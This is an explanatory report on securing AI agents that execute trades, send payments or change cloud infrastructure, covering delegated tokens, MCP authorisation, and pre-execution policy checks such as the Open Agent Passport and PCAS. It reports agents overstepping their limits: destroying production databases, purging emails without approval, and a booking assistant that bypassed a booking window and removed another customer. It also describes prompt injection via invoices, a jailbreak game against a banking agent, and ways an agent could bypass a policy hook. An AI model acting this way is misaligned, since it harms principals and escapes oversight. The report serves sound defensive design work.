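# Security and compliance requirements for AI agents that execute trades, send invoices or provision cloud resources

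## What changes when an agent acts instead of advising

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and performs actions through tools. Some agents only search and summarise, while others can place an order with a broker, issue an invoice or change a server. *Types of AI Agents*, a list from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, includes agents that execute trades or manage infrastructure among those the industry is beginning to explore. The security and compliance requirements for such agents determine which actions may run, who must approve them first, and what a firm must be able to show afterwards. Many of these rules are older than language models and were written for employees or conventional software. An agent fits neither category well, because it holds credentials as a program does, but what it does with them depends on text it reads while working.

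If an agent only advises a company to pay a supplier, an employee still has to enter the amount in the banking portal and confirm it. An agent that can act sends the payment itself, and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may learn of the payment only after the money has gone.

### The tool-call cycle

A language model by itself produces only output for other software to read. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out how that output becomes an action. The developer's application sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the parameters it takes. The model reads this context and returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a function name and parameters. A billing agent might emit `pay_invoice(supplier="S-204", amount=1840.00, currency="EUR")`. No money has moved yet. The application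 reads the call, carries out the payment through the bank's interface and sends the result back to the model, which then makes another call or finishes. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the running.)

Developers can place controls outside the model, between a tool call and its execution. They can also leave no room for such controls without giving it much thought. Anthropic offers a ready-made tool runner that executes calls as they arrive, and tells developers to write the loop by hand when they need human approval, custom logging or conditional execution.

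A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends a strict mode that makes every call match its schema, but a payment of 184,000 euros matches the schema as well as one of 1,840. The guide's advice to have the application fill in whatever it already knows does more for safety. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, code can attach the order number to the refund call, so the model cannot get it wrong.

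A developer cannot list an agent's calls in advance the way they could for an ordinary script. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the sequence of calls emerges while the agent runs, from context that includes retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Some of that context comes from people the principal has no reason to trust.

### What the person was also doing

An employee who enters payments into a portal also checks them, usually without being told to. A 184,000-euro invoice for printer paper would look wrong, and a new bank account for a familiar supplier would prompt a phone call. An engineer about to delete a database might notice the word "production" at the top of the window and stop. When an agent takes over these tasks, the checks disappear without any error message. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей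 ошибке* that an agent mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

Employees can also miss serious errors, though. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong. Citi said, according to The Independent, that a payment of that size could not actually have left the bank.

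Human attention failed twice and worked once, and Citi says a limit was in place behind it throughout. This is a reason to rely on written rules instead of employees' vigilance wherever someone can write them. A cap on each payment blocks absurd amounts, a list of approved bank accounts blocks unfamiliar payees, and separate credentials for test and production keep an agent out of the wrong environment. It is harder to write a rule for the vaguer suspicion that a plausible invoice from a real supplier has arrived at an odd moment or in an odd tone.

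### Three agents

The harm from an unnoticed mistake depends on what one action costs, how fast the agent can repeat it and whether anyone can undo it. Three hypothetical agents differ a good deal on all three points.

Suppose the trading agent, which manages a 10,000-dollar account, should buy 500 dollars' worth of a 40-dollar share but enters 500 as the quantity. The order is now for 20,000 dollars. A broker that does not lend will refuse it, but one that lends against the account may fill it, and a 5 per cent fall in the price then costs 1,000 dollars, a tenth of the account. The agent can also lose money by trading too often. If each purchase and resale of the full balance loses 0.1 per cent to the gap between buying and selling prices, a hundred rounds lose close to 1,000 dollars, even though no single trade looks wrong, and software can send a hundred orders in minutes. The agent can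 cancel an order until someone fills it. After that, the only remedy is a compensating action, which offsets an action that nobody can undo. For a filled order, this is the opposite trade at the current price.

The billing agent invoices customers and pays suppliers, and these tasks carry very different risks. A wrong customer invoice causes some embarrassment and requires a credit note, although a faulty price in a month-end run can reach thousands of customers before anyone complains. A wrong supplier payment costs the full amount, and getting it back depends on the bank and the recipient's honesty. An ordinary technical fault can also duplicate a payment, for example when the bank's reply times out and the agent tries again.

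The platform agent resizes and deletes databases in a company's cloud account. A bad resize slows the service or raises the bill until someone changes the size again. A deletion can destroy the company's data, and recovery depends on the last backup that the agent could not also delete. Deletions can also happen too quickly for a person watching to intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a wipe that took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged mass deletion.

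The amount an agent can spend is a poor measure of how tightly it needs to be controlled. Without borrowing or short selling, the trading agent can lose at most 10,000 dollars. The platform agent's worst action costs nothing to run, so a spending limit would not stop it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would let the billing agent draft payments but not send them, and would keep the platform agent out of production.

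### Four causes of harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. A single incident can therefore have several causes. Separating them is still useful, because a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

The simplest kind of failure is a mistake by the model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a subordinate agent that worked out a folder path incorrectly and then deleted the user's home directory. In another of the paper's cases, an agent purged a user's emails without approval. The user said the agent had summarised its own conversation history and lost her instruction to wait.

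Excess permissions rarely start an incident, but they determine how far it spreads. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the entire file system. An insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up those logs. The agent has the necessary access, so it deletes them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more privileged actor to use its authority for them.

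Outsiders mostly manipulate agents through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. The billing agent, for example, might act on a line about new bank details in a supplier's invoice. Such an attack breaks the principle, stated in *AIRGuard* (2026), that outside content may inform an agent's reasoning but must not authorise an action.

An agent can also exceed what its principal allowed while pursuing its task, even when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to get around the permitted booking window and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Such cases can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents an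 agent that was working in a permissive environment under conflicting instructions and took unauthorised steps after reading routine material that nobody had planted.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker. Apart from injected instructions, the most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21), ahead of goal overreach (10) and disregard of instructions (7). The researchers assigned these causes from summaries of each report, although one of them read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label.

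These numbers probably undercount attacks, because a deleted database is hard to miss, while a firm that loses data to a hidden instruction may never find out or may not disclose it. The numbers are still a good reason to design controls for ordinary mistakes first, since a ceiling or a withheld permission limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

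Authentication establishes which actor is making a request, and authorisation determines what that actor may do. When the trading agent connects to its broker, a secret key authenticates it, and the broker's settings for that key control whether it may read balances, trade or withdraw money. Firms that get authentication right can still neglect authorisation. Authentication keeps out impostors who lack a valid key, but in the patch, gym and home-directory cases the genuine agent did the damage with access it already had.

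Least privilege is the rule that an actor should have only the permissions its present task needs. The trading agent needs no right to withdraw money. The billing agent needs no access to supplier payments while it issues customer invoices, and the platform agent can resize databases without any right to delete them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, go further and recommend short-lived identities with permissions for one task, so that an agent never inherits everything its user may do. The industry and government experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. (One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for agents.)

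It is hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Granting broad permissions recreates the problem of the patch agent, but *AIRGuard* found that coarse rules also block legitimate work.

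The Australian Signals Directorate warns against systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that has gone stale. A check on each call can still miss the combined effect, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that individually authorised actions may together violate policy. For example, forty payments of 900 dollars would each pass a 1,000-dollar limit but take a total of 36,000 dollars from the account.

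### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops a wrong action before it takes effect, a detective control reveals one that has happened, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. A human trader's mistake at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022 triggered all three within an hour. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the sequence of events.

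A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the quantity field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system let traders override. Two hard limits that nobody at the desk could override stopped $248 billion of the basket. Further blocks cut the remainder to $189 billion, which an algorithm began selling in slices. Automatic controls suspended another $163 billion during the selling. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order, by which time $1.4 billion of shares had sold. The firm lost $48 million. One monitoring team escalated none of the alerts it received, and another sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

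The warnings, which relied on a person reading them, failed. The hard limits worked without human attention, but they were in the wrong places. The FCA concluded that there was no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The firm's New York desk had had such a block since 2013.

Cancellation worked here because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds leaves no time to cancel, so detection can only start the recovery. Preventive controls therefore matter more when actions are faster and harder to reverse.

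### The order in which an action meets its controls

*Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under policy, gives the central part of the sequence. The software first rejects calls that are malformed or name an unknown tool. It then compares the tool, its parameters and the current state with written rules, and each rule leads to one of three outcomes: run the call, ask a person, or refuse. Where authority is unclear, it refuses. A supplier payment by the billing agent would meet the full set of controls in roughly this order:

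1. Before any call exists, least privilege limits which tools the agent has, and filters screen the invoice for planted instructions.
2. The payment system authenticates the agent and establishes which principal it acts for.
3. Software outside the model checks the form of the call and then applies the policy check, a test of this one payment against written rules on amount, payee and running total.
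4. If the rules require it, a person approves the payment. The amount and payee must not change between that approval and execution.
5. The bank applies its own hard limits, which neither the agent nor its user can override at that moment.
6. The payment runs. Monitoring compares the result with what the agent requested, and a kill switch can stop further payments.
7. If the payment was wrong, the company tries to recall it or takes a compensating action.

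The audit record is a protected entry showing who did what, under which authority and policy, and with what result. It has to start at the second step. It also has to include refused calls, because a run of refusals may be the first sign that someone is steering the agent.

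## How a system knows which agent is acting and for whom

When the billing agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier, the service has to identify both the agent and the finance manager it works for from the credential attached to the request, but some credentials make this impossible.

### Borrowed logins and static keys

The quickest way to set up the agent is to give it the finance manager's login. The payment service then treats every payment the agent makes as hers and logs it under her name. If a payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent made it. She also can't shut the agent out without changing her own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this kind of sharing as common. Sharing a login is a particular problem in finance, where firms need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever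 made a transaction cannot later deny it.

An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop has the same defect, because it can use everything the employee can. An agent at Amazon similarly inherited its operator's permissions.

Many developers give the agent an API key instead, a long string that a service accepts in place of a password. The key distinguishes the agent from the manager, but anyone who copies it can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. NIST points out that keys also tend to be left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A service account, an identity issued to software instead of to a person, at least puts the software's name in the log. But if the agent works for forty employees, the log still doesn't show which of them wanted the payment.

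### How a delegated token works

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person grant an application limited access to a service without handing over a password. It relies on an authorisation server, which in a company is often part of the system employees already use to sign in. The billing agent would get its access in these steps:

1. The agent's application sends the finance manager's browser to the authorisation server, along with the application's identifier and the permissions it wants.
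2. The manager signs in there, so the agent never handles her password. The server shows her which application wants access and what for, and she consents.
3. The server returns a one-time code, which the application trades for an access token that expires after, say, ten minutes.
4. The agent attaches the token to its payment request, and the payment service checks it.
5. The token lapses after ten minutes, unless the manager or an administrator revokes it first.

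An attacker might intercept the code in the third step. To keep the attacker from using it, the application generates a secret at the start and sends the server only a hash of it. Redeeming the code later requires the secret itself, which the attacker lacks.

OAuth 2.0 leaves the contents of the token open. A signed token that suits an agent would contain at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What the payment service checks |
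|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | the company's authorisation server | It trusts this server, and the signature is genuine |
| `sub` (subject) | the finance manager | She may make payments |
| `act` (actor) | the billing agent | This agent may act for her |
| `aud` (audience) | the payment service | The token is for this service and no other |
| `scope` | `payments:create` | The permission covers this type of request |
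| `exp` (expiry) | 10:10 | The time has not passed |

A token for the company calendar would fail the audience check, and an attempt to change a supplier's bank details would fail the scope check. But the `payments:create` scope doesn't limit the amount. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer permissions, such as one payment of up to 2,000 euros to supplier S-204.

Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it, as with an API key. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps. The agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it.

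### Workload identity and token exchange

These steps don't prove that the application asking for access is the billing agent. A developer could give it its own password, but that would add another static secret to a configuration file. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, avoids the stored secret. Its companion program, SPIRE, checks details of the running process, such as its machine and container, against a register of known workloads. If they match, SPIRE issues the process a short-lived cryptographic identity. Booth and colleagues name this as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

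Workload identity establishes which program is running, but not what instructions the agent has been given or whom it is acting for. Someone can rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the container or its identity, and one container can serve several people at once. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) present the view of the password-manager company 1Password that agent identity is several separate problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication.

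Token exchange links an agent to the person it acts for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also develops OAuth, standardised it in 2020. The agent presents two tokens to the authorisation server, one representing the manager and one representing itself, and receives a third that contains both identities. The `act` field in the table comes from this third token. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token carries only the manager's identity. Impersonation gives a company short-lived credentials but is otherwise the same as letting the agent borrow the manager's login.

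### Passing authority to another agent

Agents can also delegate to other agents, and authority should shrink each time. Suppose the manager may pay invoices of up to 50,000 euros and edit supplier records. She lets the billing agent spend up to 2,000 euros in total on existing suppliers within the next hour. The billing agent gives a second agent read access for ten minutes to match invoices to purchase orders. It gives a third agent permission to make a single payment of 1,840 euros to supplier S-204, valid for two minutes.

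The billing agent has only permissions that the manager has, and the third agent has only permissions that the billing agent has. No token should outlast the one it came from. Under these limits, an attacker who plants an instruction in an invoice might take over the matching agent but could not use it to pay anyone.

The policy check still has to track the running total of spending, because narrowing what each token allows doesn't limit that total, and neither does a limit on each payment. If the billing agent gives each of ten payment agents a token for the full 2,000 euros, together they can spend 20,000.

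Token exchange can record the whole delegation chain in nested `act` fields, with the current agent outermost and earlier ones inside. Under the standard, the receiving service bases its decision only on the principal and the current agent, and the earlier names are for information. The standard also leaves it to the authorisation server to narrow each token's authority, so a badly configured server can issue a token with more authority than the one it received. Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, would carry the context of the original request along the chain, which NIST says could help ensure that authority shrinks with each delegation. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, calls long chains an open question and tells firms that depend on them to expect to be pioneers.

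### How long revocation takes

A payment service can check a token in two ways, which differ in how quickly a revocation takes effect. The faster check verifies the token's signature with the authorisation server's public key, without contacting the server, so it cannot detect a revocation. If the manager revokes a ten-minute token after one minute, it keeps working for nine more, and an agent that pays every two seconds could make 270 payments in that time. The service can instead check the token with the authorisation server on every request. Revocation then takes effect at the next payment, or once any stored response expires, but each payment needs an extra network call and payments stop if the server goes down.

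Delegation makes the delay longer. The token exchange standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the billing agent's token does not by itself revoke the tokens other agents got from it. Suppose the manager revokes the billing agent's token just after that agent has handed work to a second agent with a new ten-minute token. If the second agent can trade its token for another in the last few seconds, access continues for almost twenty minutes, and every further handover can add ten. A company can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it was exchanged for.

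Short token lifetimes are also impractical for long tasks. A six-hour month-end run would need thirty-six ten-minute tokens, and the manager will not sign in for each one. OAuth therefore provides refresh tokens, which let an application get new access tokens without another sign-in. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) expects agents to make this pattern more common because they can keep working long after the user has left. The refresh token then becomes the long-lived credential that an attacker would want to steal. Revoking it prevents the next renewal, but the current access token still works until it expires.

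On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). To retire an agent, a company also has to remove the agent's accounts from every system. Booth and colleagues are considering using SCIM, an existing standard for creating and deleting accounts automatically, to do this.

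### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits. An MCP server offers tools, such as an accounting system's payment function, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's application that connects to the server. WorkOS (2026) maps these roles onto OAuth, with the client obtaining tokens and the server checking them.

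The Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional, and it remained optional in the revision of 28 July 2026. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent take their credentials from the local environment, which often holds static keys. A company can therefore follow the protocol and still have the problems that borrowed logins cause.

The rules are much stricter for remote servers that do support authorisation. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to state which server it wants a token for, and a server to reject tokens meant for any other. A server that calls a further service needs a separate token for it and must not forward the one it received. If an accounting server passed the agent's token to the bank, the bank could not tell the server from the agent. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived access tokens.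 For applications that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, they must also replace the refresh token each time the application uses it.

The July revision added six refinements, several for clients that use more than one authorisation server. A malicious server may trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Clients must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. They must also store credentials separately for each issuer and register again if the authorisation server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The preferred way to register is now a published document describing the client, and the older method, in which clients registered themselves on the spot, is deprecated (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

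When a client needs another permission partway through a task, it should also request again the ones it requested earlier. This prevents the task from failing because an earlier permission was lost, but it works against least privilege because the agent's authority can grow during the task.

Employees would also face a consent screen for every server they connect. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an extension, released on 18 June, that lets a company's sign-in system grant access to approved servers centrally. The extension builds on another IETF draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. The core protocol also relies on drafts, including version 13 of OAuth 2.1, and these may still change. Tigera, which sells network security, welcomes all six refinements in *MCP's Auth Hardening* but notes that the specification still does not cover agent identity, delegation,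 audit or the authorisation of individual requests.

### NIST's project and the wider initiative

NIST published its concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues propose a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence that would build working examples from commercial products and produce a practice guide. They want to adapt existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, so that a company can tell agents from people, link each agent to a user and trace its actions.

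Much is still undecided. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. They also ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action or convey what it intends. The first project would cover only agents inside an enterprise, not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would be little help to a supplier whose customers' agents place orders with it. Its three suggested uses are office work, security, and software development and deployment. The last is close to what the platform agent does, but none of them involves trading or payments.

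*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In answer to a separate NIST request on agent security, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect and the identity systems that organisations have deployed. NIST followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. Galluzzo still called the project "planned" in a notice for a conference session on 10 November, so companies now deploying agents have no practice guide.

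The project feeds into the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines in the following months and listening sessions from April. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reported that the sessions would include the financial sector. So far, the initiative has not produced a mandatory rule on agent identity for companies.

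### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

Suppose a salesperson who has no right to make payments asks the billing agent, in the company chat, to pay an invoice from a friend's firm. The agent uses a valid token from the finance manager, so every check in the table passes. This is the same confused-deputy problem as with the patch agent that deleted the firewall logs.

Better identity does help here. If the agent must act under a token for whoever made the request, the token's subject is now the salesperson, and the payment service rejects the request. The agent's software must then keep each user's tokens strictly separate, even when one task involves several people. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* includes agents that act for multiple users among the cases authorisation systems need to handle.

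A related attack works on MCP servers that pass requests on to another company's service. Such a server may use one fixed identifier with that service for all its clients. Once the manager has consented to that identifier, the service may skip the consent screen next time. An attacker who registers a client with the MCP server can then send her a link and collect the resulting code without her consent. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding a request.

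None of this helps if a document gives the agent the wrong purpose. A line in a supplier's invoice can cause the agent to pay into a new bank account, or the agent can misread the amount, even though the manager started the task and the token correctly identifies her and the agent. A narrower token could fix the payee and amount in advance, as could a mandate, the signed record of what a payer has authorised an agent to buy or pay. But if the agent supplies those details after reading the invoice, the token will authorise the wrong payment. The system has to compare the payee and amount with something the agent did not write, such as the purchase order or the list of approved bank accounts.

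## Checking each action against written policy before it runs

A policy check can stop some of the wrong payments that a valid token would let through. A company that instead puts its rules in the agent's instructions relies on the model to follow them. *COMPASS* tested whether seven models would do so in eight industry scenarios, each with a company's own lists of allowed and forbidden requests. The models handled more than 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly, but they refused only 13 to 40 per cent of forbidden requests with adversarial wording. Newer models may refuse more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt still cannot serve as a policy enforcement point, where software allows or blocks a request. A model may not follow its instructions, and it leaves no evidence that a rule was applied. Its refusals are useful as a first filter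 because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach the policy check.

### Allow, deny or escalate

A policy check is a function that takes the tool call, the agent's credential and the rules, and returns a decision to allow, deny or escalate to a person, with a signed record of that decision. If the billing agent proposes to pay 1,840 euros to supplier S-204, the function might return "allow" because the credential covers payments, S-204 is on the approved list and the amount is under the cap.

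*Agentao* adds the current state of the system as an input, which any rule about running totals needs. It also ranks the rules so that absolute prohibitions come first and a broad permission cannot cancel a restriction set for one task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would give the function more inputs, including whether anyone can reverse the action and whether the instruction came from the principal or from something the agent read. The check then applies to the action as well as to the data, so it can stop an agent from paying anyone listed in the supplier file even if the agent may lawfully read that file.

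### The Open Agent Passport, line by line

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification, with a working implementation, for checking an agent's actions against policy before they run. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. The paper's sample passport lets a research agent fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Separate policy packs contain the rules for each kind of action, such as a refund or a data export. A hook in the agent's software holds every tool call until the check returns a decision.

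For a supplier payment, the algorithm runs like this:

1. It denies the call if the passport is not active. A suspension takes up to 30 seconds to reach every copy of the service.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list this capability. An agent that may only issue invoices fails here.
3. It looks up the policy pack for supplier payments and denies the call if there is none.
4. It compares the passport's assurance level with the minimum in the pack. The level reflects how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the passport, from a self-declaration up to financial records. If the level is too low, the answer is "deny".
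5. It tests each rule in the pack against the call's parameters and the passport's limits. Every rule describes a forbidden condition, such as an amount above the cap, and the first match produces a denial with a reason code.
6. If the passport requires approval, it escalates the call to a person.
7. It allows the call.

Every outcome of the policy check produces a signed log entry with the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. The check uses no language model, and its rules can only compare values and look them up in lists, so the same inputs always give the same decision.

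Escalation to a human approver happens after the rule checks, so the approver can stop a payment that complies but cannot allow one that breaks a limit. The published algorithm treats approval as a setting on the passport, so requiring approval only for payments above 2,000 dollars would need an extra rule. The implementation doesn't include escalation yet, and companies that want it have to build it into their own applications.

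### When the policy service is down

The third step handles a missing policy pack, but the algorithm can't run if its server has crashed. The hook must therefore deny the action when it gets no response. OAP requires this behaviour, known as failing closed. Operators can choose to allow the action instead, or fail open, while they develop or migrate a system, and the log records that choice.

If the system fails open, meaning that actions run unchecked when the policy service is down, an attacker can get around every rule just by overloading that service. Failing closed, which blocks every action until the service recovers, is safer but also stops legitimate actions. The billing agent can't pay suppliers during an outage, though most can wait a few hours. The trading agent can't sell a falling share, and the platform agent can't add capacity to an overloaded system, which may be what took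 the policy service down.

A company can run a second copy of the policy-checking service. It can also store the rules for a few actions, such as cancelling an unfilled buy order, next to the tool so that those actions stay available during an outage. It should decide this in advance, because an engineer in the middle of an outage will be tempted to switch off the check.

### What the check takes on trust

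Uchibeke states three assumptions: the agent's software calls the hook, the policy engine evaluates the rules as written, and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The first is the most fragile. If the billing agent can run code and holds the bank's API key, a short script can call the bank directly without running the hook. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checks in an agent's framework can miss some execution paths, which confinement at a lower level can cover. Another remedy is to put the check in a gateway that holds the bank's key, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway lacks the key it needs to make a payment.

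The decision also depends on who supplies the facts. OAP's sample rules for refunds require the agent to provide an amount, a currency and a reason code. The agent gains nothing by misstating the amount, because the refund runs with the same amount that was checked. But it can give a false reason code and still pass, as long as the code is on a list, because the rules don't test whether the reason is true.

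Even a call that is accurate when checked can act on a different resource when it runs. If the platform agent gets permission to resize `orders-db` and someone then points that name at another database, the approved call resizes the wrong one. The survey describes a system called ZTAC that identifies the object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow a call, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

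OAP checks actions, not content, so it can restrict who receives an email but not what the email contains. It also isn't designed to stop harmful side effects of permitted actions, or exploits in the operating system the agent runs on. Version 1.0 doesn't model one agent delegating to another.

### What the tests measured

Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 calls to the hosted service, and 99 per cent of calls took less than 77 milliseconds. These times exclude the network trip between the agent and the service. A version running on the agent's own machine took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a separate Python process. Both delays are negligible for a supplier payment but long for fast trading.

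The security test was a public game in which players competed for a 5,000-dollar prize by trying to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The first tier's permissive policy set high limits and allowed any recipient, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) succeeded. In 202 attempts the model never requested a transfer, and the policy let almost all the others through. The fifth tier had a restrictive policy, and none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

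Both tiers used the same model, interface and checking software. In several sessions, players convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate, but the policy engine still denied the resulting call. The game therefore supports the narrow claim that persuading the model does not change the engine's decision.

The paper doesn't show how well a usable policy would perform. The fifth tier gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so disabling the agent would have scored just as well. (Elsewhere in the paper, Uchibeke writes that this tier allowed transfers to listed recipients within limits, which is hard to reconcile with zero capabilities.) Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate transfers the policy allowed or wrongly blocked, or the success rates for the three tiers in between. Players also chose their own tier, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded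 the company that develops and operates the tested implementation, and discloses this interest and some of these limitations.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it also measures how many tasks the agents completed. The agents had to complete a verification step before changing any data. With no enforced rule, 4.3 per cent of changes were unauthorised, and the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks. A second design divided the work into phases and restricted the agent's actions in each. The rate of unauthorised changes was almost the same, at 4.4 per cent, but task completion fell to 20 per cent. The third design let the agent plan freely but blocked any tool call that would change data before verification. None of its 467 changes came before verification, and it completed 49 per cent of tasks, about the same as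 with no rule.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Some company rules cannot be checked by looking at a single call. A shop may require refunds to go back to the original payment method, and a hospital may require a supervisor's approval before anyone opens a record. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, which handles such rules by keeping a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with each event linked to the earlier events it depended on. Before an action runs, PCAS traces those links backwards and applies rules written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language whose queries always finish.

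In one test of PCAS, each agent in a group assessing drug side effects needed approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement, the agents made 42 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. PCAS blocked every such query, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. These extra steps raised the average time per trial from 66 to 103 seconds.

The best-known result for PCAS is a rise in compliance from 48 to 93 per cent on customer-service tasks. The researchers picked six tasks, each designed to tempt an agent into a particular violation, and ran each one five times with three models, for a total of 90 runs with PCAS and 90 without. No run with PCAS broke a rule. The percentages are pass rates, so the other 7 per cent are runs the agent failed for other reasons, such as poor planning after a refusal.

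A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks in the same benchmark. Task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. These gains better indicate what a company could expect across its ordinary work. On a benchmark of planted instructions, Palumbo and colleagues also tested a strict rule about where information came from. The rule cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

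The platform agent can also run shell commands, whose text may reveal little about their effects. Tether, a system built by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command reads, writes and tries to send, then applies the changes and releases the requests only if the rules allow them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the inventory's confidential label carried over to the report.

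On two benchmarks of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope but wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one and 5.0 per cent on the other. Its scope excludes the details of what happens within external systems such as databases. Tether can block access to these systems but cannot track data through them, which limits its use for an agent that manages databases.

### Requiring a proof before execution

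*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter test for financial agents, using Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Compliance officers would write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the day's available capital. Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, would translate the rule into Lean ahead of time. When the trading agent proposed an order, software would generate a mathematical statement that the order complies with the rules. The order could go out only if Lean's checker verified a proof of that statement, so the design fails closed.

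Rashie reports no tests of the design. The quoted speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access rules. Amazon measured how long a Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate an access request, which is a different task from checking a proof about a trade.

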